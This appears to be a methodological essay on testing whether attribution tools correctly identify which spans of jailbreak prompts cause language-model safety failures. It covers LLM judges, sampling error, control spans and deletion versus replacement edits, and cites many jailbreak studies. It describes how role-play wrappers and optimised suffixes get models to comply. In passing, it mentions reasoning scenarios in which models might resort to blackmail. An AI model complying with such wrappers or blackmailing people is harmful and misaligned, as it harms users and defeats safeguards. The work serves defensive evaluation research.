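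Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, used a judge with four labels: harmful, partial, refusal and confused. A partial response gives some harmful content but leaves out details or adds heavy caveats. Attacks that disguised the request succeeded 62.3% of the time if partial responses counted as failures, and 7.1% if they did not. Niloy and Rahaman chose to count them after seeing the judge's results. In a removal test, the experimenter should decide how to count partial responses before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick the rule that makes the highlighted span look like the cause.

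Some responses fit more than one label, as when a model condemns an act and then explains how to carry it out. Maple and colleagues therefore score each response separately for how acceptable it makes the act seem and how much practical help it gives. For most kinds of harm, a response counts as unsafe if it gets the highest score on either scale. Finer labels are harder to apply consistently, though. When nine people assessed the same 40 responses, their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict but 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scales.

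Deleting a span can also change how useful the harmful responses are. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that models' benchmark performance fell further as jailbreaks added more tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Cutting a long wrapper could therefore make harmful responses rarer but more useful. A test that counts only failures would record this as an improvement.

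### Errors by the judge

Most experiments produce too many responses for people to read, so another language model usually acts as the judge. Its mistakes affect comprehensiveness in a predictable way if they are equally common before and after the deletion. Let a be the share of harmful responses that the judge misses, and b the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is then:

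$$F_{\text{measured}} = (1-a)F + b(1-F)$$

The measured drop is the true drop multiplied by 1 − a − b. Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels and found that it missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those errors, the rates of 0.80 and 0.15 for Prompt 1 would appear as 0.74 and 0.45, and the comprehensiveness of A would shrink from 0.65 to 0.30. The measured rate could not fall below 0.379, even if the deletion stopped the attack completely.

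However, error rates from one set of responses may not apply to another. If this judge had wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in the full benchmark, the measured unsafe share would have been at least 37.9%, but it was only 18.65% under attack. The human-labelled responses were probably harder to judge on average than the benchmark responses, many of which may have been plain refusals.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) had two judges score the same 12 million responses from a small model. One put the jailbreak success rate at 4.4% and the other at 0.3%. The more lenient judge's errors also varied between prompts, and nearly all the successes it reported on the 20 prompts hardest to jailbreak were false. A prompt whose wrapper has lost an important span may well resemble those hard prompts, so most of the failures that seem to remain could be false alarms.

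Judging errors that fall unevenly across the groups being compared are a bigger problem than frequent errors, because they can create a difference where none exists. Niloy and Rahaman first used a judge that looked for a fixed list of refusal phrases, and it counted attacks as successful 16.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. A judge that assessed the content gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1-8B often wrote its refusals with curly ones. The phrase-matching judge therefore counted at least 49 of that model's 250 responses as successful attacks when they were refusals, which accounts for about 20 of the 24 percentage points between the models. Deleting part of a prompt can also change the style of a refusal, for example by ending a role-play in which the model refused in character.

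*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against 6,642 human labels and found that they often did little better than chance. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Accuracy would probably be higher in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. The results are still a good reason to check a judge on the experiment's own responses instead of relying on its published accuracy. Judges were also sometimes wrong when they agreed almost unanimously, so adding more judges can't replace human labels.

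One correction the study proposes is to multiply the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In a removal test, researchers have to measure precision separately for each condition. With the error rates from the example above, 90% of the flagged responses to the full Prompt 1 would be harmful, but only 28% of those to the version without A. Using 90% for both would put the estimated failure rate without A at about 0.40, when the true rate is 0.15. The correction also doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed, so people should label some unflagged responses too.

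### First words and full responses

Generating and judging full responses is slow, so researchers who test many changes often look only at how a response begins. Kumar and Ahuja searched for small changes to a model's internal values that would turn a successful jailbreak into a refusal. They counted a change as successful if the response began with the same token as the model's refusal of the plain request.

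This shortcut fails when a harmful response and a refusal start with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja found that this happened in 10.0% of their pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.5% for Gemma-2-2B. It was rare for most kinds of attack and very common for a few. In one example, the model first declines and then complies in the same response. A test based on the first token would count that response as a refusal with or without the highlighted span, so the span would appear to have no effect.

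Looking at a few more tokens helps only somewhat. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model leaned towards words of compliance or refusal as it wrote, and used the average over the first five tokens to predict whether the full response would be a safety failure. Across four models and three attacks, the prediction had an AUC of 0.771. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy varied widely, from 0.964 for one attack on Llama to 0.520 for another on Qwen.

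A shortcut with that record can help choose which spans to test, but the test itself needs full responses. Judging truncated responses causes a similar problem. Niloy and Rahaman's content judge received only the first 500 characters of each response, so it could not have detected harmful material that came later.

### Sampling error

One response per condition isn't enough, even with a perfect judge. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave models the same prompts with five different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. At temperature 1.0, a setting with considerable randomness, 12% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal on some runs and compliance on others. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, the range was still 5% to 12%, partly because of small variations in computation and partly because of judge errors.

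Repeated sampling makes it possible to calculate how much of a drop could be due to chance. With n responses in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two failure rates is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)}{n} + \frac{F_2(1-F_2)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. An interval calculated this way contains the true difference in about 95% of experiments. With 50 responses per condition, the running example gives these results:

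| Comparison | Failure rates | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Prompt 1 and the version without A | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Full Prompt 2 and the version without C | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Prompt 1 without A and without B | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 |

Removing A has a clear effect, since even the smallest drop in its interval is large. The result for C is compatible with no effect, a drop of 0.20, or a small increase. Fifty responses are also too few to show whether B matters more than A, so they can't be used to test a tool that ranks one above the other.

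Detecting small effects takes far more responses. If the measured rate drops from 0.80 to 0.75, the interval for the drop excludes zero only with at least about 530 responses per condition. An experimenter would need about 1,100 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size. Collecting that many is rarely worthwhile for a single span, and reporting that the effect is small or absent is more honest than claiming it is zero.

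Published comparisons often rest on fewer responses than this. Niloy and Rahaman tested a defence that rewords the prompt. Attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 12 times out of 20 with the defence and 10 times out of 20 without it. By the same formula, the increase of 0.10 in the success rate has an interval from about −0.21 to 0.41. Niloy and Rahaman rightly say that the difference is too small to support a strong claim.

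The formula breaks down when a condition produces no failures, because it then treats the failure rate as known exactly. If a deletion leaves no failures in 50 responses, the true failure rate could still be about 6%. At that rate, an attacker who can try the same prompt hundreds of times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Many responses to one prompt also show only what happens with that prompt. Testing whether a tool's highlights are generally faithful requires many prompts, and 50 responses to each of ten prompts are weaker evidence than one response to each of 500 prompts. Testing many spans also risks false positives. Among 20 spans that have no effect, about one can be expected to have a 95% interval that excludes zero. A surprising result should therefore hold up in a new set of responses before anyone relies on it.

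### Control spans

A large, well-measured drop can still mislead if the attack is brittle, meaning that almost any edit would break it. Attacks that append a string of optimised tokens can be brittle because a search procedure chose the tokens to work together in one exact order. Deleting the highlighted tokens stops the attack, but deleting any others might stop it too.

Control spans can reveal this. A control span is an unhighlighted span of matched length and position, which the experimenter deletes in the same way. The following invented example compares two prompts in which a tool highlights five tokens of the wrapper:

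| Deleted | Brittle attack | Localised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The five highlighted tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Five other tokens, average of several control spans | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Comprehensiveness of the highlight | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Comprehensiveness beyond the controls | 0 | 0.65 |

The highlighted tokens have the same comprehensiveness in both prompts. Only in the localised attack is there evidence that the tool chose the right ones. The last row comes from subtracting the average score of the control spans, K, from that of the highlighted span:

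$$\left[F(x) - F(x \setminus S)\right] - \left[F(x) - F(x \setminus K)\right] = F(x \setminus K) - F(x \setminus S)$$

The failure rate of the full prompt cancels out, so once an experimenter with a limited budget knows that the attack works, they should use the budget on the two kinds of deletion.

Several control spans are better than one because a single control might happen to contain an important phrase or only filler. They also allow a simple check that doesn't depend on the standard error formula. If the highlighted span were no different from 19 control spans, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of producing the largest drop among all 20 spans.

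The control spans have to resemble the highlighted span in every respect except the highlight. They should come from the same part of the wrapper, since deleting an opening sentence may do more damage than deleting one in the middle. If the highlight is a complete sentence, each control should be one too, because deleting half a sentence leaves broken grammar. No control should include any part of the request. Even well-matched deletions can leave text unlike anything people write, so replacing the span is worth trying as well.

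DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler control. They ranked tokens at random, calculated the averaged comprehensiveness and repeated this ten times to get a baseline for judging other scores. On film reviews, the random rankings scored 0.058 on average, while LIME, gradients and attention weights scored 0.187, 0.142 and 0.129, so all three methods found words that mattered more than random ones. On reports of clinical trials, attention weights did no better than chance, scoring −0.002 against −0.001 for random rankings.

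Deleting random tokens is an imperfect control for deleting a highlighted phrase. Random tokens are scattered through the text, so deleting them damages many sentences, while deleting a phrase damages one or two. In a jailbreak, some of the random tokens may also be part of the request. The random-token comparison that Hu and colleagues made for Token Highlighter has this weakness. Either problem may cause random deletion to prevent more failures than a matched control would, making the highlight look worse than it is.

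Tests that alter each token in turn have built-in controls. According to Zhao and colleagues, such tests often show that only a small subset of tokens drives a jailbreak's success. They can show this because they also measure how little effect altering the other tokens has. If altering almost any single token stopped the attack, the attack would be brittle, and highlighting any few tokens would be arbitrary.

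Highlighted tokens may have contributed to the failure even if removing them reduces failures no more than the control removals do. In the brittle attack above, the model does fail less often without them. But a reviewer would take the highlight to mean that these five tokens matter more than their neighbours, and the controls show that they don't.

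## Replacing the span with natural text

Deleting a span can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution input. The output may then change because the prompt is broken, regardless of what the deleted words contributed. This is the main objection to deletion tests. Its classic statement, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), argues that a model's response to an input with missing parts depends partly on arbitrary factors, such as the random initialization of its weights. A deletion score reflects those factors as well as what the model learned, although readers take it to measure only what the model learned.

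Deletion can also give ambiguous results. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, imagine two reviews that differ only in their last word, "good" or "bad". A tool correctly highlights that word in both, and deleting it leaves two identical texts. The classifier must give both the same label, so the label of one review doesn't change and the test counts a correct highlight as wrong.

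### Evidence that deletion breaks inputs

Much of the early evidence comes from masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in blanks. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) replaced the highest-ranked words in a text with an "unknown word" token, one at a time, until the classifier's prediction changed. They tested two toxic-comment classifiers with similar F1 scores, one built on BERT (90.3) and one on the related model RoBERTa (90.7). The prediction never changed for 9% of comments with the BERT classifier and 86% with the RoBERTa one. Masking also moved the texts' internal representations away from those of ordinary texts, which Crothers and colleagues think probably caused the inconsistency.

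A classifier whose verdict never changes may also be behaving correctly. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. Crothers and colleagues conclude that these scores can be used to compare explanations of one model, but not to compare how interpretable different models are. The same caution applies to comparing comprehensiveness across protected models.

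One remedy is to train the model on text with missing tokens. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned models on batches in which half the examples had a random share of their tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. They then used a statistical test to check whether the masked inputs were in-distribution for the model. This avoids the older practice of retraining the model after each removal, which takes a lot of compute and measures a different model from the one of interest. But it has a similar drawback for studying safety failures, since fine-tuning a chatbot on prompts with gaps could change the refusals that the experimenter wants to explain.

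Chatbots are usually decoder-only models, which are trained to predict the next token, not to fill in blanks. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often edited film-review sentences were out-of-distribution for two versions of the decoder-only model Gemma-2b. They counted a sentence as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of edited sentences that were out-of-distribution, averaged over edits to between 10% and 50% of the tokens. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to edit.

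| Edit | Instruction-tuned Gemma | Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Mask or "unknown word" token | 93–100% | 0–2% |
| Blocking attention to the tokens | 63–81% | about 0% |
| New text from another language model | 1–11% | 0–2% |

The kind of edit also affected which highlighting method looked best. On the instruction-tuned model, the closer of the two to a chatbot, rankings of the methods were similar across three replacement models. The rankings from deletion, masking and blocked attention agreed poorly.

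These figures probably overstate the danger for safety tests. The sentences were short, and up to half of their tokens were edited. Deleting one complete sentence from a long wrapper often leaves text that a person could have written. Models also don't always misread unusual text. Users often send chatbots typos and fragments, and a suffix of optimised tokens is stranger than what most deletions leave. Comparing against control spans addresses much of the objection, because deleting them should damage the text about as much as deleting the highlighted span. The objection still applies when the highlight has no good match, for example when it is the one sentence that connects the rest of the wrapper.

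### Equalising how much each tool removes

Some tests blank out tokens at random instead of deleting a fixed set. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies and corrects a flaw in two of these tests, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness.

Both start from a tool's importance scores, where token i has a score sᵢ between 0 and 1. In the sufficiency test, each token keeps its embedding with probability sᵢ and otherwise gets an embedding of zeros. In the comprehensiveness test it keeps its embedding with probability 1 − sᵢ, so the important tokens tend to disappear. The effect of an edit is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after it:

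$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{v}\left(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p'_k}\right)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

Here v is the size of the vocabulary, and p and p′ are a token's probabilities before and after. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of likely tokens don't overlap at all. The tests divide by Δ₀, the effect of blanking the whole input:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{drop}}}{\Delta_0}$$

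Δ labeled "keep" is the effect when important tokens tend to stay, and Δ labeled "drop" is the effect when they tend to be dropped. Higher is better on both tests.

Both tests are flawed because a tool that gives tokens high scores on average keeps more of them in one test and removes more in the other, so it can do well on both even if it ranks the tokens badly. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while the established method DeepLIFT kept 20 words and got only 0.087.

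Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here m is the number of tokens. Suppose one tool scores four tokens 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a second scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Without the correction, the sufficiency test keeps an average of 1.2 tokens for the first tool and 2.8 for the second. With π set to 0.5, α is about 0.46 for the first tool and 2.07 for the second, and the test keeps an average of two tokens for each. π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC are the original formulas with these adjusted scores. Huang and Chan calculated them at values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarised each curve by the area under it.

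After the correction, random scores came last on π-Soft-NS for both models tested, averaging 0.427 and 0.365, while the best methods averaged 0.505 and 0.467. On π-Soft-NC, however, three of the eight real methods did worse than random scores on one model, and two did on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context than smaller values of π allowed or the methods ranked the top tokens in the wrong order. Either way, the result is discouraging for safety highlights, which usually cover much less than half of a prompt.

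The correction equalises how much each tool removes, but an embedding of zeros still corresponds to no word. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their edited inputs may differ from natural text. The Hellinger distance rises with any change in the output, including when the output becomes nonsense. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the average π-Soft-NC for one model was above 1.5 for every method, including random scores, so the partly blanked inputs changed the output more than a completely blank input did. A safety test can equalise removal without this metric by comparing two tools at the same highlight length and using the failure rate as the outcome.

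### What each edit keeps the same

The common edits differ in what they leave alone and in what they change by accident:

| Edit | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The wording of the remaining text | Length, the position of later tokens and often grammar |
| Padding with a filler token | Length and position | Grammar, and the prompt gains tokens that users rarely type |
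| Bounded noise | Length, position and roughly the original embeddings | Some embeddings no longer match any word |
| Natural replacement | Grammar, topic and, with care, length | The new words bring their own associations |

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) scores tokens by adding bounded random noise to their embeddings. For each token, it finds the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's most likely next token unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these limits to each token in turn and records how far the probability of the original next token falls. Noiser scored higher than nine other methods across six models, but these scores came from the uncorrected Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so some of its lead may reflect how many tokens it kept or removed. The method is also poorly suited to confirming that a span caused a failure, because its limit excludes any noise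 strong enough to change the model's most likely next token.

Activation patching also stays near natural inputs, by copying internal values between runs on two ordinary prompts. Natural replacement requires no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it on commercial models too.

### Building a replacement

A counterfactual replacement is natural text that differs from the original span only in the property under test. Suppose span A in Prompt 1 of the running example gives the model a role to play. To test whether the model would still comply without the role, the experimenter replaces span A with a sentence of the same length and on the same topic that gives the model no role.

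A single replacement can't answer this, because the failure rate might fall merely from losing the exact words of A. The experimenter therefore needs two new versions of the span: s₊, which rewords it and keeps the role, and s₋, which rewords it about as heavily and leaves the role out. The effect of the role is the difference between their failure rates:

$$\text{Effect} = F(x_{S \to s_+}) - F(x_{S \to s_-})$$

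Any damage from rewording should affect both versions and largely cancel. In the following invented results, deleting A has the same effect in all three cases, but the replacements lead to different conclusions:

| Span A | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deleted | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Reworded with the role | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Reworded without the role | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

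In case 1, the role matters, with an effect of 0.55. In case 2, the attack depends on the exact wording, since even a version that keeps the role fails. In case 3, almost any sensible sentence works in that position, so the deletion probably stopped the attack by damaging the prompt.

For a fair comparison, the request should stay unchanged, as in a deletion test. The replacement should match the original span's length in the tested model's tokens, since sentences with equal word counts can differ in tokens. It should also serve the same grammatical function and contain nothing that might itself prompt a refusal, such as a warning. People who don't know the hypothesis can check whether the two versions differ in anything besides the role. The experimenter should settle the replacements, like the rule for counting partial responses, before seeing any failure rates.

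*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), which studies why models refuse harmless requests, used a language model to rewrite texts at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 keeps every entity, event and action and changes only the wording, level 2 may drop one of them, and level 3 may drop any number. The same levels can be used to rewrite a wrapper. A failure rate that falls steadily from level to level suggests that the content matters, while a sharp drop at level 1 suggests that the exact words do.

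### ConceptX

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, a highlighting tool that looks for the content word that most influences a model's response. It deletes or replaces many different sets of content words, runs the model on each edited prompt and measures how similar in meaning each response is to the original. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. One version deletes the words, another replaces them with neutral words that GPT-4o mini suggests, and a third replaces them with antonyms.

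Amara and colleagues tried the scores as a jailbreak defence on 1,113 prompts of fewer than 60 tokens from a safety benchmark. They edited only the top-scoring word in each prompt and gave the result to Mistral-7B-Instruct. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 0.463. The table gives the rates after the edit:

| How the tool chose the word | Word deleted | Antonym substituted |
|---|---|---|
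| At random | 0.383 | 0.348 |
| TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores every token | 0.312 | 0.343 |
| ConceptX, scoring by deletion | 0.242 | 0.308 |
| ConceptX, scoring by neutral replacement | 0.281 | 0.309 |
| ConceptX, neutral replacement aimed at "harmful" | 0.315 | 0.317 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini for the most harmful word | 0.233 | 0.278 |

Paraphrasing the whole prompt gave 0.328. Self Reminder, which doesn't try to find a responsible word, did best with 0.223.

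The main result, a drop from 0.463 to 0.242, came from deleting the word ConceptX chose rather than replacing it. Deleting a random word lowered the rate to 0.383, so the choice of word accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.22 drop. When the word was replaced with an antonym, the advantage over a random choice shrank to 0.04.

The antonym results aren't a clean test of replacement either, because the tool inserted a random word for the many nouns that have no antonym. Amara and colleagues suggest that deletion worked better because it disrupts the sentence's structure and meaning. That disruption is useful in a defence, but it exposes a test of an explanation to the out-of-distribution objection.

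Many of the test prompts are also short, plain questions, such as one about the penalties for possessing a drug. The most influential word in such a question is usually part of the request, so changing it changes what the user is asking for. The experiment shows that ConceptX can find words on which a response depends, but it provides little evidence about which part of a wrapper gets a model to comply.

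### Alarming words and harmful content

Dangerous-sounding words often appear in dangerous requests, so a highlight on such a word leaves open whether the model reacted to the word or to what the user wanted. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, separated the two in a preregistered experiment, fixing the list of alarming words and the labels before looking at any outcomes. Kwon sorted existing prompts into four groups of 120 and recorded how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused them:

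| | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless request | 59% | 8% |

In a logistic regression, harmful content added an estimated 5.12 to the log-odds of a refusal, and alarming words added 2.20. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm, and that alarming words have a smaller effect, which appears when the model refuses harmless requests.

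The coefficients are less exact than they look. The model refused every harmful prompt, so in an ordinary logistic regression a larger coefficient for harm always fits the data better, and no finite estimate exists. The value of 5.12 must therefore depend partly on a limit in the fitting procedure. Kwon treats 2.20 as an upper bound. The harmless prompts with alarming words all came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that sound dangerous, and those without such words came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Other differences between the two collections may account for part of the effect.

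Alarming words also cannot raise a refusal rate that is already 100%, so Kwon repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, compared with 12% of harmless requests with alarming words. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for alarming words. If each group again had 120 prompts, the 95% interval for the seven-point difference is about −5 to 19 points, so the words may have had no effect on refusals of harmful requests.

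A more basic weakness is that Kwon compared different prompts, and even within one collection, harmful requests that contain alarming words may ask for different things from those that don't. Editing a single prompt avoids this problem. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Across eight models, refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rate by at most 2 points. This is good evidence that the words caused many of the refusals, although only language models checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning.

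A similar replacement in harmful prompts lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, so wording can affect refusals even when the request is harmful. Kwon's groups with 100% refusal could not have revealed this effect. But for a quarter of the harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues found no harmless synonym that kept the meaning. In those prompts the word names the harm, so any replacement also changes the harm.

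Both experiments concern refusals of requests that have no jailbreak wrapper. They help explain why a model refuses, and the words they identify would tend to have negative comprehensiveness in a jailbreak. To explain why a wrapper works, an experimenter would use Zhang and colleagues' design but edit only the wrapper.

### When replacements disagree

A given span can be deleted in only one way but replaced in many. When Zhang and colleagues picked a suitable synonym at random, refusals fell by 4 to 24 points. Picking the synonym their method rated least likely to cause a refusal lowered them by a further 2 to 8 points. Most of the effect came from losing the original word, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the particular synonym chosen. Still, an 8-point difference is larger than many effects a test might try to detect. The ratings, which averaged each word's influence over many prompts,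 also barely predicted how much a particular swap would change refusals in a particular prompt. A replacement that worked in one wrapper therefore has to be retested in each new one.

The type of edit can matter as much as the choice of word. Amara and colleagues also edited film reviews and measured how far a classifier's sentiment score moved. Deleting the top word from one version of ConceptX on Mistral-7B moved the score by 0.253, and replacing it with an antonym moved it by 0.321. For a random word, the figures were 0.133 and 0.201. Using an antonym instead of deletion added 0.068 in both cases, so the larger effect is not additional evidence for the highlight.

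Even a "neutral" replacement is hard to define. One of ConceptX's examples lists "restricted" as both a neutral replacement for "uninhibited" and an antonym of it.

Ge and colleagues deal with the many possible replacements by searching for one that changes the model's prediction. They combine two measures into a score:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Validity}}{\text{Proximity}}$$

Validity is the share of inputs for which changing the highlighted features changes the prediction. Proximity is the average distance between the original and the changed input. An explanation scores well on both if small changes to the highlighted parts change many predictions. These measures work for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text.

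When failure rates are estimated from samples, trying many replacements can also produce an apparent effect by chance. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 replacements and collects 50 responses to each, and the true failure rate is 0.80 with the original span and with every replacement. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 0.69 on average. Reporting only that replacement would suggest that the span has an effect of 0.11 when it has none. The experimenter should either collect new responses for the chosen replacement or report the average and range across all the replacements.

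A replacement can also hide a real effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested sentences in models' written reasoning, in scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, or borrowed from other models or contexts, had almost no effect. Replacements that the same model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The borrowed sentences often didn't fit, and the models ignored them or soon returned to their earlier plan. The result may not fully apply to wrappers, which aren't the model's own writing. It still suggests that an awkward replacement can make an important span look unimportant, which is the opposite of the error a clumsy deletion can cause.

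Some spans, such as suffixes of optimised tokens, have no natural counterpart. Replacing such a suffix with a readable sentence changes the tokens and also makes the prompt far less strange, so if the attack then fails, the test doesn't show which change was responsible. Shuffling the suffix's tokens is more informative because it changes only their order and keeps most of the strangeness.

Differences in failure rate among replacements can be useful. If five versions of span A all omit the role, and four bring the failure rate down to about 0.20 while the fifth leaves it at 0.70, the fifth has probably kept something that the others lost. Comparing the five sentences may show that the attack depended on, say, the span's urgent tone and not on the role it assigned.

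## Keeping only the span

Deleting a span tests whether the failure depended on it. To find out whether the span was enough to cause the failure, an experimenter does the opposite and deletes the text around it. For classifiers, DeYoung and colleagues score the result with a measure they call sufficiency:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

The first term is the same as in comprehensiveness, and m(r)ⱼ is the classifier's probability for the same label given only the highlighted part, r. If a classifier is 90% confident from a whole film review and 85% confident from the highlighted words, the score is 0.05. Low scores are good, so "sufficiency gap" is a clearer name. The gap can also be negative, which means the classifier is more confident given only the highlights. For LIME's highlights on a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average gap was −0.154.

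Papers differ on whether a high or low score is good. Sun counts how often a model's prediction stays the same when the model gets only the highlighted span, so a high score is good.

### Keeping the request with the span

Since a wrapper span without a request cannot cause a safety failure, the unchanged formula would give C and D in Prompt 2 of the running example a gap of 0.80 each, the largest possible. The test therefore keeps the request, R, with the span, whether or not the tool highlighted it:

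$$\text{Gap}(S) = F(x) - F(S + R)$$

| Wrapper span kept with R | Failure rate | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.75 | – |

Keeping only B leaves a gap of 0.65 because the request rarely succeeds with only B around it. Deleting B also stops most failures, so B is necessary but not sufficient. Keeping only C leaves a gap of just 0.05, but deleting C changes little, so C is sufficient but not necessary.

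The last row gives the baseline. Suppose a model complies with the plain request 70% of the time and with the full prompt 80% of the time. Keeping only a full stop from the wrapper would then leave a gap of about 0.10, so the full stop would look sufficient. A small gap is evidence for a span only if the gap for the request alone is much larger.

Keeping B and deleting A produce the same input, so B's gap equals A's comprehensiveness. More generally, the gap of any span is the comprehensiveness of the rest of the wrapper. The rest is usually much longer than the highlighted span. If a tool highlights 20 tokens of a 400-token wrapper, the deletion test removes 20 tokens and the keeping test removes 380. The remaining text may refer to a character or rule that was deleted, and the attack may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the deleted text with neutral text can repair some of these references.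 Control spans help here too. If unhighlighted spans of the same length leave equally small gaps, the tool's choice of span made no difference.

Sufficiency is also harder to establish statistically than necessity, because showing that C is sufficient means showing that its gap is small. The interval for C's gap is the same as for its comprehensiveness, so 50 responses per condition can't rule out a gap of about 0.20.

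Developers can also train a model to do well on these tests. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly inflated a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on normal inputs. Their method worked because a highlight on its own and a text with the highlight cut out both look different from normal inputs, so a model can learn to treat them differently. An auditor who tests a vendor's guard should therefore use some edits that the vendor could not have anticipated.

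### Adding the span to requests the model refuses

*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes a sufficient feature as one that changes a model's decision when it is introduced. This suggests a second version of the test, which starts from requests that the model normally refuses and adds the span to each:

$$\text{Gain}(S) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[F(S + q) - F(q)\right]$$

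If Q, the set of requests, contains only the original request, the gain adds no information beyond the gap, because the two always sum to the effect of the whole wrapper. That effect is 0.75 in both prompts, so B has a gain of 0.10 and C a gain of 0.70.

Testing C on other requests shows how far the result generalises. Suppose C has a gain of 0.70 on R but an average gain of 0.05 on 40 other requests. Its effect then depends on some connection with R, and blocking C in other requests would prevent few failures. If the average gain is 0.60, C weakens refusals in general, and the span can be reused in attacks. In that case, researchers can publish the score without publishing the span.

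How requests are selected can bias this test. If an experimenter picks requests that the model refused five times out of five, some will be requests it would accept fairly often, and their measured failure rates will rise in the next round of sampling whatever the experimenter adds. The experimenter can remove this bias by collecting new samples of the plain requests at the same time as the samples with the span. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length in the same position shows whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

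### Four possible outcomes

Deleting the span may stop most failures or leave most in place, and so may keeping only the span and the request. The experimenter should decide what counts as "most" before seeing the results.

| After deleting the span | After keeping only the span and the request | Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures mostly stop | Failures mostly continue | Necessary and sufficient: the span accounts for this failure | A and B together |
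| Failures mostly stop | Failures mostly stop | Necessary but not sufficient: the attack needed the span and something else in the wrapper | A or B |
| Failures mostly continue | Failures mostly continue | Sufficient but not necessary: the span was enough, and so was something else in the wrapper | C or D |
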